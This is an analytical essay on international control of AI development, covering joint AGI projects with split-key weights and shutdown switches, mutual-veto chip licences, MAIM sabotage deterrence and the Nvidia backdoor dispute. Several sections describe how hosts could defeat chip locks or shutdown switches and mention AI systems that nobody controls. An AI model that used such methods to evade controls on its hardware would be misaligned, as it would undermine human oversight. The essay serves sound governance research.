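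This monopoly would make cheating easier to recognise, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would not have to find out what a country did with its ore, as they would if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. The consultants also thought that good scientists would be more willing to join an organisation that built reactors than one that only policed them, and that its staff would then know enough to spot new ways of cheating.

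They did not expect guards to protect a plant from the country it was in. They proposed distributing the plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. That country would also need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, which would give the others time to respond.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version there on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for swift punishment, which no great power could veto, for offences such as seizing one of the Authority's plants. The Soviet Union replied that states should first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and that the veto should stay. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's plan by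 ten votes to none, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find so many obstacles that better policymaking alone would probably not have saved the plan. One was that the Soviet Union would have had to allow a survey of its uranium at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until later and could still back out. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets had only "two cards", American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both first. Many American officials also expected the United States to stay ahead for years and saw little reason to give up that lead. Zaidi and Dafoe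 think the veto was probably worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been war.

Stalin was not seeking a deal either. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building it.

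The United States and China would have similar trouble agreeing on who should give up what first. A joint AI project would also have to take over work that private companies are already doing in several countries, whereas governments ran the nuclear programmes of 1946. And a country that seized a computing centre could use the chips that day instead of waiting a year to benefit.

### One facility and a ban everywhere else

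*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a similar monopoly for AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the work people do. The consortium would run the only facility allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. Member states would ban larger runs everywhere else and require cloud companies to refuse them. They would also track AI chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out. The consortium would begin with safer versions of existing models and build stronger ones only after proving these safe.

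The facility would be in a neutral location, with its sensitive systems cut off from the internet. Any country could join the ban and share the benefits, but only vetted researchers would work on the most advanced systems. Hausenloy and colleagues would also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which might be more inventive but would be harder to secure.

They do not discuss whether governments would agree to this, and they give no voting rules. Their ban would also be weakest against governments, because a state with its own data centre does not need a cloud company. The consortium would still depend on verification, because its members would have to check on one another. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a different sequence, in which states first restrict frontier training and later allow one joint project, while the restrictions still bind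 everyone else.

The ban distinguishes these proposals from a "CERN for AI". CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share the cost of machines that few could afford alone, but its members have not promised to stop doing their own physics research. A similar AI laboratory could give researchers more computing power or speed up work on safety, but it would not restrain anyone, because each member could still build its own frontier models.

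A joint facility binds its members only if they cannot easily do the same work without it, so they must give up their separate capacity or never build it. Britain's veto over the Thor missiles hardly restrained the United States, which had plenty of other missiles. The facility must also rely on things that no single member controls, such as shared keys, foreign sites or imported equipment. Otherwise a state could take over the project by seizing the building.

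### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) sets out a much more detailed plan and includes a draft treaty. The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had argued for Intelsat as a neglected alternative to the usual models, CERN and the wartime Manhattan Project, on the grounds that people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

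The project would have nine founding members. Five, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to take part, but it could join later. China could buy a share as an ordinary member.

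Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The aim is to get far enough ahead to be able to slow down or pause at dangerous moments. The proposal accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but treats more control over how it is developed as well worth that.

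The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, including non-members that had kept to the training limit and not attacked members. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the models' weights and divide them among the founders by secret sharing, so nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

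### Who could force or block a decision

Two-thirds of nine founders is six. The table assumes all equity carries votes and that any founder can use the switches without asking the others.

| Decision | What it requires | Who can force it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | More than half the votes | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major decisions | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | The United States with at least five other founders and enough votes | The United States alone, or any four founders |
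| Decrypting the weights | Six founders | Any six founders, with or without the United States | Any four founders |
| Shutting down the data centres | One founder | Any founder | Nobody |

Major decisions, which include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what principles it should follow, need two-thirds of the votes. The United States needs another 14.7% of the votes to reach that threshold. The eight other founders together have 15%, so the nine can narrowly pass a decision without help. If some of them refuse, the United States has to find the missing votes among other countries. Countries outside the founding group could have at most 33% of the votes, slightly too little to block a decision that all the founders support.

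The draft treaty, however, leaves out the requirement that six founders agree. The United States and the countries that bought the last 23% could together hold 75% of the votes. They could then outvote the other eight founders on major decisions, including amendments to the treaty.

The voting shares also depend on who buys the equity. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of the voting equity. Unless the rules fixed the American share of the vote at 52%, the United States could then reach a two-thirds majority alone, and the missing founders' requirement would be the only check on it.

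For decryption, however, each founder counts equally, regardless of its equity. Any six of the United States' eight partners could therefore decrypt a model without it, provided they had the encrypted file, and any four could stop it from decrypting one. Even with all its Five Eyes partners, the United States would be one founder short of the six needed. It could formally veto the release of the weights, since that is a major decision, but the encryption would not enforce the veto.

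This gives the junior partners an unusual amount of power. New Zealand might own 1% or 2% of the project, yet it would have the same share of the key and the same access to the switches as the United States. The author suspects that the United States would not accept the switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would then keep its chips even if other founders destroyed theirs.

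### If the host seizes the data centres

Forethought includes the switches and the split weights mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has produced AGI. Suppose the project has a million chips, half in the United States and the rest divided equally among the other eight founders. If every country seized the chips on its territory, the United States would have 500,000 and each of the others 62,500. At the speed assumed earlier, the American chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days. This distribution is far from the balance that Oppenheimer's group wanted, in which a seizure would leave no country at a disadvantage.

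The switches are meant to offset this imbalance. But the host could block a shutdown signal, so licences that expire would protect the other founders better. If the host seized the centre, it would at least be obvious, because foreign staff would report it or suddenly fall silent, whereas cheating in a secret data centre may go unnoticed for months.

Splitting the weights protects a stored copy of the model better than one in use. Chips have to decrypt the weights to train or run a model, and a host that controlled the building might then copy them from the chips' memory. Preventing this would take the strong tamper resistance that chip locks still lack.

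The founders would also have to decide how often to require consent. If six of them had to approve every working session, any four could halt the project over an unrelated dispute. If they approved decryption once and left the model running, the host would have months to copy it.

### Weights, people and chips that leave the project

A thief or a disloyal member who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere, beyond the reach of the voting rules and the switches. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. A joint project would have that help, but Forethought acknowledges that such a project could be harder to secure than a purely American one because it would involve more countries.

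Staff take knowledge with them when they leave. Hausenloy and colleagues would make researchers sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and would bar them from similar work afterwards. These rules would be hard to enforce against a scientist who went home to work for a country that had left the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets. But Klaus Fuchs, one of the project's British scientists, passed information about it to the Soviet Union.

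A member of a joint project can rebuild what it gave up, as Britain did after joining the Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Britain paused its own bomb programme during the war and transferred its expertise to the American one. It restarted its programme after the United States used the bomb, and tested a weapon in October 1952. Intelsat for AGI would leave the United States much better placed to rebuild than Britain was, because the project would probably hire American companies, whose staff and facilities would remain if it collapsed.

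Members could also keep a lot of computing power at home. The draft treaty limits large training runs but not the number of chips a country may own, and it lists the right to buy advanced chips as a benefit of membership. A member with a million chips for ordinary business could exceed the 10^27 limit in 29 days. The plan would therefore need a way to monitor or lock chips outside the project. Without one, members would give up little more than permission to use those chips for large runs.

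The chip-making countries could also put pressure on the United States by refusing to sell it chips or the machines needed to make them, such as the extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment that prints the finest circuits. The threat of this could give the United States a strong reason to join and stay. It would be much less useful in an emergency, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years.

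### The case against concentrating power

A successful project might be more dangerous than the rivalry it replaced. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that the project could become powerful relative to any single member state, and that creating it might take unprecedented coordination. A monopoly would also remove the competitors who might expose its mistakes or offer a safer design.

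The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 also argued that a complete monopoly on atomic energy would be hard to live under, and proposed that an international authority control only the dangerous activities. Dangerous activities are harder to separate from safe ones in AI, because a model built for one purpose may turn out to be useful for many others.

Forethought's note argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one democracy acting alone, because each member will fear the others and demand safeguards. This is a good reason to prefer the joint project to an American government monopoly, but a weaker reason to prefer it to several competing companies under regulation. The note lists concentration of power among the main reasons to doubt the plan, along with bureaucracy, poor decisions and the novelty of the arrangement. The author has since grown more hesitant,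 because AI's self-improvement may be less explosive than once seemed likely and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

People in other countries would have even more reason to worry. The author concedes that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by a single country. China could buy equity and votes but would have no part of the key and no access to the switches. Even if it bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision alone. The Chinese government might see a project that began by training the largest models in history as an American-led attempt to win the race.

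Countries outside the project would get a share of its profits, access to some of its models and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But they would have no technical means to enforce that commitment. They would rely on the goodwill of a group that expected to become far stronger, as with Russia's hypothetical promise of restraint before 1914.

The founders might face a similar problem among themselves. The draft treaty is interim, and they would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. They would negotiate the replacement after AGI had been achieved, when the United States might need its partners' money, talent and equipment much less than when it signed.

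## Shutdown switches held by rival states

The founders of a joint AI project could hold shutdown switches for data centres they owned together. A more drastic arrangement would give each rival a switch for chips the other had bought and installed on its own territory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the study of international uses of flexHEG chips discussed earlier, calls this a mutual veto. In its simplest form, each bloc's chips would need operating licences from the others, so each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to renew the licences.

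### Leverage for the state that is behind

Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto regularly. Like the power to force a shutdown by refusing to extend a ruleset, it is meant to give a lagging state bargaining power. Suppose the leading bloc has a million AI chips and the lagging bloc has 200,000. If the lagging bloc withholds its licences and the leader retaliates, neither has any working chips, and the leader loses its 800,000-chip advantage.

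This threat is believable only if the lagging bloc would rather see both sides stop than let the leader continue. In an ordinary trade dispute it probably would not, since its own chips would stop too. It might prefer this if it believed the leader was months away from a decisive military advantage.

The leader would give up a lot, but it might accept the veto to remove its rival's reason to attack, as in Fearon's argument about rising states. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a narrower promise, such as not to build missile defences that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Lagging states have good reason to hold out for more, because by the time someone invented a weapon the promise did not cover, they might be too far behind to bargain.

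A narrower veto could cover only training runs that push the frontier and large new deployments of existing models. The lagging state would have few such projects of its own to lose, so its threat to use the veto would be more believable, and most everyday computing would continue. But this veto is harder to build, because a chip would have to recognise frontier work instead of checking for a licence. The veto might also come too late if the leader already had a model that could do AI research. *The Closing Window* warns that running such a model could drive rapid progress without another large training run.

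Either veto works only if one government can stop the chips alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions proposals under which several independent jurisdictions would have to agree before anyone could disable a chip, though nobody has designed such a system in detail. That rule would protect owners from a hostile government but also take away the lagging state's leverage.

### Three ways to stop the chips

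A rival can withhold a licence from a distance, but states could also agree to cut the power to a data centre or to keep chips switched off while foreign inspectors watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues that proposed the 10^24 FLOP limit, allows several of these methods. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities, where rivals could more easily watch the chips and disable them. Verification could include giving a remote off switch to the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If inspectors could not be confident about what some chips were doing, the operator would have to power them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

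The table compares the three methods. The times for cutting power and unplugging chips are rough estimates.

| Method | Who acts | How fast | How reversible | Whether the host can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld licence | A rival government or joint issuer | When the current licence expires, in hours to weeks | A new signature restarts the chips | Only by defeating the locks |
| Cutting power at a monitored site | The operator, perhaps on its government's orders | Minutes | The operator restores the power | Yes, almost at once |
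| Powered-off chips under inspection | The operator unplugs them and foreign inspectors watch | Hours or days | The operator reconnects them, which takes longer if it has dismantled the servers | Yes, but inspectors would see it or report that the host had expelled them |

Only the licence lets a rival act without the host's cooperation, and it depends on stronger locks than exist today. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of possible checks, licences added to today's chips through firmware are very unlikely to be secure against a government. Cameras inside the data centre might help by exposing attempts to tamper with the chips. A remote switch for the Executive Council would need similar locks, and it would have to work by letting the chips' permission to run expire, since a host could block an order to stop.

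Cutting the power needs no special chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point, and they treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when other monitoring leaves doubts. But the operator controls that point, and its government can order it to restore power. Other states could check from outside that the site remains shut down by measuring its power draw or heat, but they would also need to know about any on-site generators. By the catalogue's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, so a determined government might be able to power them secretly.

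On-site inspectors give better assurance, especially if the operator has taken the servers apart. The catalogue gives the example of AI chips stacked on a table, without the cooling and network connections they need to run. If the chips were still in their racks, a host could expel the inspectors and restart the chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would then pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspection teams should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. That would be too slow for chips that are ready to restart, so inspectors would have to live near the site.

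Decisions under the treaty would also take time. A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspecting a suspicious site would require a consensus of the Executive Council, which appears to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. If the Council used the same rule for its remote switch, neither country could switch off the other's chips against its will. Under a mutual veto, a rival could switch them off by refusing to sign.

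Destruction is the only form of shutdown that a host could not quickly reverse. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against proposing this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI models, and because they think states can track chips and verify how they are used.

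### Remote switches in practice

In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to use it, they found that someone had locked it remotely. CNN's source, a businessman from the area, said the thieves were looking for people who could bypass the lock. Even if they failed, they could still sell the machines for parts.

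Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, could remotely disable the ones it had supplied to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Officials had been discussing what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. The report relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has publicly tested the switch or shown how long it would keep skilled engineers from restarting a machine. There is better evidence that the machines need regular maintenance and updates from ASML, so even without a switch, the company could make them hard to keep running by withdrawing support.

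The F-35 fighter shows that suspicion alone can do damage. In March 2025, after the United States had suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, some European politicians and commentators feared that Washington could ground its allies' F-35s with a hidden "kill switch". The American office that runs the programme denied that one existed, and no public evidence contradicts this. But most allies that fly the F-35 depend on the United States for spare parts, software and the data that help the aircraft recognise threats. Without these, the jets could still fly but would become less effective over time.

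ASML and the United States both have leverage because they supply something their customers must keep renewing, as a licence issuer would. But those customers are friendly countries or commercial partners, and governments would probably be more suspicious of a switch held by a rival, even if they had agreed to it.

### Essential services on the same chips

In *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010), the computer-security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned that electricity meters that energy companies could turn off remotely would give hostile governments and terrorists a new way to cut off a country's electricity. The companies were planning to install hundreds of millions of these meters, and wanted the remote switch mainly to move customers who had not paid their bills onto prepayment. An attacker who controlled the meters' commands, software or cryptographic keys could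 leave homes without power even if every power station still worked.

Proposed safeguards for meters that can be turned off remotely include requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, keeping backup keys, limiting how many meters anyone could turn off at once, and letting people override the switch locally. In an AI agreement, each safeguard would also weaken the switch. A local override, for example, would let a hospital keep its chips running in an emergency, but it would also let a government do the same while breaking the agreement.

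Limiting the speed of a shutdown involves a similar compromise. Suppose a rival could stop at most 5% of a million-chip fleet each day. Operators would have up to 20 days to move urgent work to chips that were still running. But a state that had broken the agreement could get about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP from the fleet before the last chip stopped, which is 350 times the 10^24 limit.

Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting a shutdown to research chips and applying a baseline ruleset to the rest. This would be the best protection for hospitals and power grids, as long as chips could detect whether they were being used for research. That will become harder if AI models do more of the research, because running a model for a hospital and running one to design its successor are both inference.

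The draft treaty asks states to avoid putting AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers, which would make it easier to monitor the chips and to turn them off without stopping everything else. During a shutdown, a hospital could then still use its patient records, but not a diagnostic model that ran on the AI chips.

The problem will probably grow as more essential services come to depend on AI chips. A switch that could shut down all of those chips would put more pressure on a rival, but governments would also have more reason to refuse it. *The Closing Window* lists society's dependence on AI among the developments that could make restraint politically infeasible, and classes it as difficult to reverse.

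### Theft and war

The harm a third party could do with a stolen key depends on the design. If chips obeyed a signed order to stop, a thief with the key could shut them down. If chips needed licences to run, a thief could issue extra licences to keep forbidden chips working, but could not stop permitted ones. To stop permitted chips, an attacker would have to destroy an issuer's keys or block its renewals until the existing licences ran out, which would take longer and give operators time to respond. But if every licence needed signatures from both the United States and China, an attacker would only have to disable either issuer.

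A chip cannot distinguish a government that refuses to sign from one that is unable to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an unsolved problem in multi-party approval. If chips kept running when a signature did not arrive, an attack on the issuer would not disable them, but a government could not stop them by refusing to sign.

In a war, each side would have a reason to withhold the other's licences, and the side that acted first could gain an advantage. Suppose two rivals have equal fleets of chips and use 30-day licences. A state planning an attack could renew all its licences the day before, then refuse to renew its rival's. If the rival's renewal dates were spread evenly over the month, its licences would have an average of 15 days left, so the attacker would get about twice as much computing over the next 30 days. In Fearon's model,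 this would increase the advantage of going first and make peace harder to keep. The states could remove that advantage by making all licences expire on the same day, but then one missed renewal would stop every chip at once.

Governments would also expect their enemies to use the switch in wartime, so they would probably try to keep military systems off it or store unlocked chips as replacements. Aarne and Petrie consider whether flexHEG processors could enforce arms-control rules in systems such as drones, but they leave open how to build one into a drone so that its owner could not easily swap in an unrestricted chip when war broke out. A mutual veto would therefore probably restrain AI development in peacetime more effectively than it would restrain the use of AI in war.

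### Sabotage without consent

A state that can sabotage a rival's AI project can stop it without the rival's permission. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each power holds back from the most dangerous AI projects because it expects its rivals to disable them. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and suggesting how to stabilise it, not calling for attacks. Aarne and Petrie regard the mutual veto as a less explosive version of the same idea.

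*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning in reply to critics. If only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, it might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Those rivals could not rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully. The most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Other states would want to stop this recursion because it could produce an overwhelming lead or a system that nobody controlled.

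Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could disable a rival's AI projects. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most AI laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. States could start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks, giving the other side a chance to back down at each step.

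Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI may advance in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Developers might also work in hidden or widely dispersed facilities. Even if a rival could see a data centre, it might not know how dangerous its models were.

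*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. States cannot convincingly threaten to punish an activity if they need those inspections to detect it. They could threaten unrelated targets instead, but that would bring them closer to blackmail or war.

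Sabotage might also fail to stop a project, because developers can restart training from a saved copy or rebuild a data centre. The essay cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Its author has taken part in exercises in which players sabotaged American and Chinese AI projects, and has not yet seen the sabotage halt AI development. Wildeford and Delaney add that the threat of retaliation might deter the saboteur. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

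In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not require an exact red line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet no one has used a cyberattack to take down its power grid. States could make their limits clearer through regular talks, and a small act of sabotage would itself be a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursive self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds and can work even if nobody knows who was responsible.

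The reply is convincing about retaliation but weaker on observability. A vague threat can protect a power grid because everyone would notice a blackout, but an intelligence recursion inside a rival's data centre might look like ordinary AI research until it was well advanced. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on inspections and other forms of transparency, and argue that the danger of sabotage will give them a reason to. That may be true, but the system would be least reliable before they agreed. MIRI's essay recommends red lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

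Even its supporters see MAIM as a way to gain some years, not a permanent solution. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects it to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing the situation, and warns that it can work only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that MAIM would also require the leading AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage. A licence system would not need this weakness, since designers could give the keys to named governments and try to keep everyone else out.

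Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, states would agree in advance to allow sabotage, as a last resort, against a country that appeared to be developing superintelligence in breach of the rules. Other states could launch cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical". Signatories would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression or to retaliate. But a nuclear power whose data centres had been bombed could still retaliate, and no chip lock would prevent it.

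## The Nvidia backdoor dispute and trust in whoever designs the lock

A state could stop a rival's chips only if someone had built in a way to do it. Nvidia, an American company, would have to do this for most of the advanced AI chips now in use. In the summer of 2025, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether it already had.

### The H20 summons

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced AI chips to be able to confirm their location. They wanted to stop smugglers from taking the chips to China. That July, the US government lifted its restrictions on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules so it could be sold to Chinese data centres. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of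 backdoors in the H20 and to supply documents. A backdoor is a hidden function that lets someone other than the owner observe, control or disable a device.

The regulator's notice gave two grounds for suspicion. American lawmakers had called for location tracking, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither shows that the H20 contained a backdoor, and the regulator has not published any code, key or test result that would. The lack of published proof is only weak evidence that the chip had no backdoor, because a well-made one is hard to find and Nvidia does not publish its designs.

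Beijing had some reason to be suspicious. Researchers had already published designs for remote restrictions, including the operating licences that CNAS proposed in 2024. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. The trackers were separate from the chips, but the buyers had not agreed to them.

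Nvidia denied the accusation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August, that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He pointed out that hospitals use the chips in scanners and that air-traffic systems depend on them, and said that a built-in switch would help hackers. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a warning. He also rejected a comparison with the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone, because the owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

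### From optional software to a condition of supply

Four months later, Nvidia introduced software that shows customers where their chips are, and again said it contained no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). The product, Fleet Intelligence, also monitors the chips' condition and uses cryptography to check that nobody has altered them. Reuters reported at the time that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers.

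*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates delay-based location checks as highly effective. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. This holds only while the chip's private key is secret, because an owner who extracted the key could have another machine, close to the server, sign the replies.

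Ordinary network delays limit the precision of location checks. In fibre, an unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond can shift the estimate by about 20 miles. That is also the best accuracy the research centre CSET considers achievable, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Such a check could usually distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but it would not reveal that someone had moved a chip from a declared data centre to a laboratory across town, which matters more for an agreement that depends on locks.

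On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, but gave no start date for the requirement. Congress was already investigating chip smuggling and the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The American and Chinese governments therefore both had doubts about Nvidia, for opposite reasons.

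The Chip Security Act was still a bill in early December. As drafted, it would accept inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves as ways of tracking location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Lawmakers were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which President Trump would find hard to veto. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI security advocacy group estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

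The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. If Foster is right, a foreign government could not rely on the industry's public statements to learn what Nvidia's chips can be made to do.

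### The same circuit, described differently

An operating licence and a remote kill switch can use identical circuits, which stop the chip when a signature from someone other than the owner fails to arrive. Such a circuit is a lock if the manufacturer documents it and the buyer accepts it, but a backdoor if the manufacturer leaves it undocumented.

Nvidia answers that its software works with "the user's knowledge and consent". That is a reasonable standard for a company's customers, but it would rule out any device that could bind a state, because a government could switch off a feature it controlled. A lock in an AI agreement must stay outside the owner's control after the owner has accepted it, which is close to what Reber calls "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

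Disclosure does not solve the problem either, because a known function can conceal an unknown one. A licence check might accept an undisclosed second public key. Such a key typically takes up 64 bytes, which could be hard to find on a chip like the H100, with its 80 billion transistors. Pakistan had a similar worry about American nuclear locks, though it had no reason to oppose their stated purpose.

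The function may also change after the buyer has agreed to it. Fleet Intelligence went from optional to required for some customers in less than a year. New American rules require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller with customers in Malaysia said it would gladly promise to use the software if that helped get its orders approved. Its customers would consent mainly because they needed the chips.

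Location tracking and operating licences each seem harmless alone, but together they can also become a kill switch. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if chips need licences to operate, states could refuse to renew them for any chip that is not where its owner registered it. This might be sensible in an agreement that both sides had accepted, but it is also the combination of tracking and remote shutdown that the Chinese regulator described in its notice. According to Vietnam Star, Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features as well as backdoors.

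### Weaknesses that designers planted

Governments have learned to distrust other countries' security equipment. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries during the twentieth century. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. Many of the company's employees did not know. The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had ties to the West and never bought from it. A neutral manufacturer would therefore not be enough to reassure such governments about AI chips.

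Crypto AG could hide weaknesses because its designs were secret. Dual_EC_DRBG is more troubling because its design was public. It turned a short random number into a long series of unpredictable ones, which computers need to make secret keys. The National Security Agency (NSA) largely wrote it, and the US standards agency NIST approved it in 2006. The standard included two fixed numbers, P and Q, with no explanation of where they came from.

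A toy version, again using arithmetic modulo 17, shows why this mattered. The generator has a secret internal state, say 4. It multiplies the state by Q to produce its output and by P to produce its next state. Suppose whoever wrote the standard chose 5 for Q and three times that, 15, for P. The output is 4 × 5 = 20, which reduces to 3, and the next state is 4 × 15 = 60, which reduces to 9. Someone who sees the output, 3, and knows the secret multiplier, also 3, can calculate the next state as 3 × 3 = 9 and predict every later output.

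In the toy version, anyone could find the multiplier by division. The real standard used points on an elliptic curve, where the equivalent calculation is practically impossible, so only the person who chose the points could know the multiplier. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007 but could not show that anyone had the multiplier. After documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, NIST advised against using the method and later withdrew it.

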